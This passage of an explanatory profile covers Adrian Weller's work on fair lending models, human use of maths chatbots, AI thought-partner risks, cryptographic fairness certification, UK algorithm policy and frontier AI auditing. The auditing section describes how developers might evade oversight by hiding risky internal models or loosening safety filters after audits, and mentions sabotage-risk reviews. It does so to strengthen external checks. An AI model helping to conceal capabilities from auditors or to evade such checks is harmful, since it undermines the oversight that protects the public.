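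Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The group thinks abstention would often be hard to justify under this test, because less harmful options exist. It prefers what it calls selective friction, in which the official always sees the prediction, with a yellow flag if it is uncertain. This keeps everyone in the same process and discards no information.

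The legal argument is stronger for loans than for the paper's other case, sentencing. Judges normally decide sentences unaided, as the group acknowledges, so it is harder to call the absence of a computer's score a disadvantage. It is also unclear whether the flag would improve decisions. An official might see a flagged prediction that an applicant will repay and still refuse the loan, out of prejudice or dislike of uncertainty. Sargeant and colleagues cite evidence that most lenders' overrides are either no better than chance or favour groups that are already better off. Their case studies are hypothetical, and they say the flag's lawfulness would depend on evidence from each system in use.

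### Working alongside a model

All these proposals rely on a person to use the model's output sensibly. In *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions* (2023), Collins, Jiang and colleagues studied how well people do this. The study appeared in PNAS in 2024, with Weller and Mateja Jamnik as joint senior authors. Participants, who ranged from undergraduates to professors, tried to prove undergraduate-level theorems with help from InstructGPT, ChatGPT and GPT-4, without knowing which model they were using. The 54 problems covered six areas of mathematics. Participants first said how confident they were of solving a problem alone, then exchanged up to 20 messages with the model, and afterwards rated each response from 0 to 6 for correctness and helpfulness.

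The researchers received 25 entries with 261 rated interactions. Participants liked GPT-4 best. Correctness and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.83, but they sometimes differed. One GPT-4 response was full of errors but had the structure of a correct proof and named the right theorem, so the participant found it somewhat useful. Other responses were entirely correct but too wordy to help much.

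Some participants who doubted they could solve a problem gave full marks for correctness to a wrong answer. This also casts some doubt on the correlation, because the same person gave both ratings, and someone who can't check a proof may call it correct because it seems helpful. Others got stuck in what the researchers call "frustration cycles", in which they corrected the model, and it apologised and then made another mistake. In one case the model apologised when its answer had been right.

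Three expert mathematicians also examined GPT-4 in depth. William Hart found that it often failed at school algebra. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, noticed that when he asked for an example with certain properties, it tended to give the example first and then a faulty justification.

These weaknesses are a poor guide to the best models of 2026. AI systems have since moved from undergraduate exercises to proving results that professional mathematicians had left open. Their work is now harder to check, because far fewer people can follow such proofs. In mathematics, software such as Lean partly solves this problem, since it can check every step of a proof written in its formal language. Doctors have no comparable tool for checking what a chatbot tells them about a diagnosis.

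Weller's collaborators have since looked at "thought partners", systems that help people think through a whole problem. In *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People*, Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) warned that people could rely on these systems too much and lose the habit of critical thinking, or too little if nobody teaches them how to use the systems. In *Identifying, Evaluating, and Mitigating Risks of AI Thought Partnerships*, Oktar, Collins and colleagues (2025) set out six risks, mostly with examples from medicine and government.

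In a single conversation, the system may give generic advice, such as steering a doctor towards diseases that are common worldwide but rare locally. If the diagnosis is wrong, it may be unclear whether the doctor or the system is to blame. Over a longer period, a developer could use the system to manipulate its user, for instance by nudging an official towards policies that benefit the company. A doctor who always consults the system may also get worse at forming her own hypotheses. If a whole society depends on a few systems, an outage could disrupt something as important as monetary policy, and officials who all consult the same model may come to think alike.

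The commentary offers no data on how common or serious these problems are, but some of its suggestions would produce some. Professionals could take regular tests with and without the system to show whether their own skills were fading. Researchers could analyse saved conversations to see how much of the thinking the person and the system each contributed, and track patents and other research output for signs that ideas were becoming more uniform.

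Oktar and colleagues acknowledge that these measures have drawbacks. Collecting more data on professionals would reduce their privacy and could expose their clients' information. Efforts to keep people's thinking diverse could also become a way of controlling it. The group wants experts and the people affected to weigh these drawbacks together in each field.

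## Fairness, outside checks and advice to the UK government

A lender whose model abstains more often for some groups treats those groups differently, but people disagree about which differences in treatment are unfair. Weller has co-authored papers on this question since 2017 and has advised public bodies that have to decide it in practice.

### When equal rates leave both groups worse off

Researchers who measure fairness usually ask for some kind of parity. Treatment parity means a model ignores sensitive attributes such as sex. Impact parity means each group gets good outcomes at the same rate. *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2017), with Weller as last author, argued that these rules can be too strict. It borrowed another test from economics, where a division of goods is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone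 else's share.

They write B_z(θ) for the fraction of group z that gets the good outcome from model θ. A lender may use a separate model θ_z for each group if it meets one of two conditions:

- Preferred treatment: B_z(θ_z) ≥ B_z(θ_z′) for every other group z′, so no group would do better under another group's model.
- Preferred impact: B_z(θ_z) ≥ B_z(θ*), where θ* is a model with impact parity, so no group does worse than it would under equal rates.

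Suppose a lender's single model approves 40% of men and 40% of women. The lender replaces it with two models, which approve 45% of men and 60% of women. The rates are no longer equal, but both groups have gained, so the new models satisfy preferred impact. To check preferred treatment, the lender runs each group through the other's model. If the men's model would approve 50% of women and the women's model 30% of men, neither group would want to swap. If the men's model would approve 70% of women, women could object that their own model was worse for them, even though they do better than under parity.

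Both groups can gain because a feature may be informative about one group and useless for the other. In an example from the paper, one feature predicts well for women and another for men. The most accurate single model rejects every man, and equalising the rates means turning down women who deserved approval.

On simulated data, separate models with no fairness condition were right 87% of the time, a parity model 57% and a preferred-impact model 76%. Preferred treatment kept the 87% accuracy but gave the good outcome to 20% of one group and 84% of the other, so it is a very weak kind of fairness on its own. Preferred impact protects people better, but its protection depends on the parity model used as the baseline. A lender could choose a baseline that approves 10% of each group and then easily improve on it.

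The results on real data about reoffending, income and police stops were similar, and either condition reduced accuracy less than parity did. Imposing both at once did slightly worse than parity on the income data, perhaps because each separate model had fewer examples to learn from. Zafar and colleagues accept that parity is sometimes the right goal.

Their conditions also apply to groups, so a group can gain while some of its members lose. *Preference-Informed Fairness* (2019) argues that group rules in general protect only the average member and may allow gross unfairness to a large subgroup. *Envy-Free Classification* (2018) proposes its own version of the envy test and describes the results of Zafar and colleagues as purely empirical.

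The law is probably a bigger obstacle. Zafar and colleagues thought preferred treatment would avoid accusations of reverse discrimination, since no group would gain by switching to another group's model. But a man refused a loan that the women's model would have approved would have a strong claim of direct discrimination in Britain. Showing that men as a group would do no better under the women's model wouldn't help the lender much.

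### Checking a model without seeing anyone's race

A regulator can't compare approval rates by race without knowing people's race, which many people would rather not tell a lender. *Blind Justice* (Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues, 2018), again with Weller as last author, uses cryptography to address this problem.

Each person splits the sensitive attribute into two random-looking parts. The arithmetic works like a dial with the digits 0 to 9. To record a 1, meaning membership of a group, someone picks a random digit, say 7, and sends it to the regulator. The lender gets 1 − 7, which is 4 on the dial. Neither digit reveals anything alone, but 4 + 7 = 11, which wraps round to 1. The real system uses a dial with 2^64 positions. The lender and the regulator can each add up their parts for thousands of people and combine only the totals, so they learn how many people belong to the group but not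 who they are. Multiplication requires further encrypted exchanges.

The fairness rule they used compares acceptance rates. If a model accepts 50% of one group and 40% of another, the ratio is 80%, and a regulator might set that as the minimum. Ratios are awkward to handle in training, so the group used a stand-in:

|(1/n) × Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄) sᵢ| ≤ c

Here zᵢ is 1 if person i belongs to the group and 0 otherwise, z̄ is the average of z, sᵢ is the model's score for that person, and c is the limit the regulator sets. The sum is close to zero when scores do not rise or fall with group membership.

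The stand-in can miss a large gap in approval rates. Suppose the lender approves anyone with a score above zero, and three people in one group score 1, 1 and −2 while three in the other score −1, −1 and 2. Both groups have an average score of zero, so the stand-in shows no gap, yet the model approves two-thirds of the first group and one-third of the second.

To certify a model, the lender and the regulator run this check together under encryption. The regulator learns whether the model passed without seeing the model, and keeps a cryptographic fingerprint of it. A customer who has been refused can ask the regulator to rerun the decision, and the fingerprint ensures that the rerun uses the certified model. If the lender has swapped in a different model, this catches the swap only if someone challenges a decision on which the two models differ. The lender can also use the same tools to train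 a fair model from the start.

Certification took less than a second on each of five datasets. Training on a laptop took from one minute for 512 people to 111 minutes for about 65,000. Accuracy stayed within four percentage points of that of an ordinary fair-training method. The hardest case was a dataset on reoffending with seven sensitive attributes, where the model tended to give everyone the same prediction.

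The privacy guarantee fails if the lender and the regulator pool their parts, and the proof assumes that both follow the protocol. It is reasonable to expect a well-run regulator to meet both conditions. The check is harder to fool than the importance scores that Dimanov and colleagues manipulated, because it examines the scores people actually receive.

Weller has co-authored papers on several other approaches to fairness. Till Speicher and others used inequality indices, which economists apply to incomes, to measure how unevenly an algorithm spreads its benefits within and between groups. Nina Grgić-Hlača and others asked people which facts about a defendant an algorithm may fairly use. In 2019 Niki Kilbertus and others worked out how far a hidden common cause could undermine counterfactual fairness, the requirement that a decision would have been the same if the person's race or sex had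 been different.

All these measures are only as reliable as the records they use. In criminal justice, the records usually show arrests, and police do not catch every group's offenders at the same rate. In a 2023 paper on risk scores in US courts, Miri Zilka and others, including Weller, estimated the missing offences. Black people got somewhat higher scores than white people with similar arrest records, and the gap was several times larger when the researchers compared people with similar estimated offending. A regulator who certified such a model using arrest data would have missed most of that gap.

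### The bias review and what became of it

The shortage of data on race and sex was also a problem for government. In November 2020 the CDEI published a review of algorithmic bias in financial services, local government, policing and recruitment. The CDEI wanted organisations to use data actively to find bias, and said it was a misconception that data protection law stops them from collecting data to monitor discrimination. The public seemed willing to allow this. In a survey for the review, support for using data to tackle bias in recruitment exceeded opposition by 59 percentage points for data on ethnicity and 39 for data on sex.

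The review's most important recommendation was to require public bodies to disclose algorithms that affect significant decisions about people. These bodies would have to explain how the algorithm fits into the whole decision and what they had done to ensure fair treatment. The CDEI also asked for guidance on the Equality Act, because some methods of reducing bias could amount to positive discrimination, which the Act forbids. Using separate models for men and women, for example, would raise this question.

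Weller, then a board member, said the aim was to ensure that "algorithms are used to promote fairness, not undermine it". He also saw a chance to use data to correct historical unfairness. His statement publicly endorsed the recommendations, though the review was the organisation's work and he was not its named author.

The government took up disclosure slowly. In November 2021 it published a standard form, now called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, for public bodies to describe their tools. Use was voluntary until February 2024, when ministers announced that it would become mandatory for central government departments. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that the register held only 33 records in January. The requirement is government policy rather than a statutory duty, and it leaves out police forces and local councils, which were the subject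 of half the review.

The CDEI did not last long either, despite Weller's hopes for it in 2018. The government planned to give it a basis in law but never did. Its advisory board ended in September 2023 without a formal announcement. The government said that members had served fixed terms and that it would now draw on a wider range of experts. In February 2024 it renamed what remained of the CDEI the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, a team inside the science and technology department, and said the new name better reflected its mission. The disclosure standard has outlived the board, but a team of civil servants can't complain publicly about 33 records as an independent board could have.

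### Weapons and other advice

Weller also served as specialist adviser to the House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems. A specialist adviser briefs the members and helps them question witnesses, but only the members decide the committee's conclusions.

The committee published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, in December 2023. It urged the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, since they are hard to regulate without one. It also called for human control at every stage of such a weapon's life, better testing and procurement, and international efforts to keep AI out of nuclear command and control.

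The government replied in February 2024. It agreed that people must remain responsible for the use of weapons and repeated its commitment to human political control of nuclear weapons. It rejected the members' central request, declining to adopt a definition and holding that existing international humanitarian law was enough without a new treaty on autonomous weapons. The members' emphasis on human responsibility fits Weller's view that someone must always be accountable for an algorithm, but that position was also common among the witnesses and in the government, so it is weak evidence of his influence.

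He had earlier been one of the experts whom UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, asked to draft a global text on AI ethics. Governments negotiated the draft, and UNESCO's member states adopted it in November 2021 as a recommendation, which is not legally binding. Weller also says he is on the World Economic Forum's council on the future of AI and the board of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

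### Claims that outsiders can check

Disclosure registers rely on organisations to describe themselves truthfully. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report by Miles Brundage and dozens of others, including Weller, examined how developers could make verifiable claims about their AI, which outsiders can check against evidence. Instead of saying "We take privacy seriously", which outsiders can't check, a developer could say that it trained a model with a method that limits what the model can reveal about any one person, and provide proof. The report presented such claims as only one part of trustworthy development, which also needs laws and people to enforce them.

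Two later papers implemented this idea using zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets a company prove it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the data it used.

*Confidential-PROFITT* (Shamsabadi, Wyllie and colleagues, 2023), on which Weller was last author, applied this to decision trees, which sort people through a series of questions. Its training method limits how much each question reveals about a sensitive attribute. Suppose half the people reaching a question are women. If the question splits them into two equal branches, one 80% women and the other 20%, it reveals about 0.28 bits about sex. If both branches are still half women, it reveals none. A company could prove to an auditor in under two minutes that it had trained its tree under such limits. The auditor doesn't need to choose a test sample, which could skew the result.

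Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential-DPproof*, did the same for differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can affect a trained model. If D and D′ are datasets that differ in one record, a training method A must satisfy

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every set of possible results S. With ε = 0.55, e^ε is about 1.7, so replacing one person's record can make any result at most 1.7 times as likely, apart from the tiny allowance δ. With ε = 8 the factor is almost 3,000.

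Training achieves this by capping each example's influence on the model at every step and then adding random noise. An outsider who attacks the finished model can only show that it leaks at least a certain amount. In one audit, the attacks found a leak of ε = 1.6 when the theoretical limit was 8, which didn't show whether the claim of 8 was true. The cryptographic proof confirms that the company followed the whole procedure.

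A company could cheat by trying many random seeds for the noise and keeping the one that gave the most accurate model. To prevent this, the group had the company and the auditor choose the seed together. The company commits to a secret number, say 1011 in binary, before the auditor sends another, say 0110. The seed has a 1 wherever the two numbers differ, which gives 1101. Neither side can control the seed, and the auditor never learns it.

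The proof took about 100 hours for a model that sorts small photographs into ten classes with 91% accuracy. A hospital with a modest model could manage that, but the method is currently far too slow for a large language model. Proofs about training also give little assurance about what happens afterwards. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* points out that a certificate tied to a fixed dataset can fail when the service's users change, and proposes certificates that cover the data a company receives after release.

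### Auditing the largest developers

For the most advanced systems, human inspectors will have to do much of the checking. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors with access to confidential information verify developers' claims about safety and security. Weller is 44th of the 48 authors, and the paper states that those other than Brundage do not necessarily endorse all of it.

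The group wants auditors to examine the whole company. A report on a well-behaved public chatbot might be accurate and still miss a riskier model that only employees use. The company might also loosen a safety filter the week after the audit, or protect its public service well while leaving the model's weights easy to steal. Auditors would therefore look at computing records and how managers make decisions as well as at the models. The paper sets out four levels of assurance:

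| Level | Duration | What auditors see | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off, and some internal documents | Deliberate concealment, or abilities that are hard to draw out | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Samples of training logs, computing records, past incidents and staff interviews | Secret training runs and problems in areas they did not sample | $1 million or more |
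| 3 | Several years | All models, training data and relevant decisions | Very sophisticated deception or compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | All of this, plus surprise inspections and hardware tests | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for any system within about a year of the state of the art, and level 2 soon for the leading companies. They thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if heavy investment began quickly. Level 3 would include cryptographic evidence about training, which the earlier proofs could provide if researchers could make them fast enough.

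Companies have reason to resist outside audits, since any auditor with access to a model's weights could leak them. Brundage's group suggests secure rooms and monitored devices, which companies already use during mergers. That should work for documents, but for testing models, one promising system that protects both the company's and the auditor's secrets had been tried only on small models.

Paying for audits is a harder problem, because if developers choose and pay their auditors, an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The group cited Enron, whose auditors failed to stop a huge accounting fraud, and wanted progress on other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026. Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu warned in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022) that weak audits could give harmful systems a false seal of approval. This risk is greatest for the low audit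 levels, because the public may hear that a system was "audited" and not ask at which level.

It is also unclear what standards a company should have to meet to pass an audit. Existing laws mostly require developers to have a safety policy but set few requirements for its content, so a company with a vague policy could do well in an audit against it. Brundage's group acknowledges this gap and leaves governments and standards bodies to fill it. Until they do, auditors can establish whether a company keeps commitments that it chose itself.

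Outside testing at the end of 2025 fell well short of the proposal. It was voluntary, and most testers had no more access than ordinary customers. Government institutes in the UK and US had tested some models before release and found faults that developers then fixed. METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks, and the group counts that review among the first level 1 audits.

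Auditors at that level rely heavily on what the company tells them. Their findings soon go out of date and reveal little about the company as a whole. To protect sensitive details, Brundage's group would also let a company publish only a summary of an audit, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. Readers would then have to trust the auditor for much of the reasoning.
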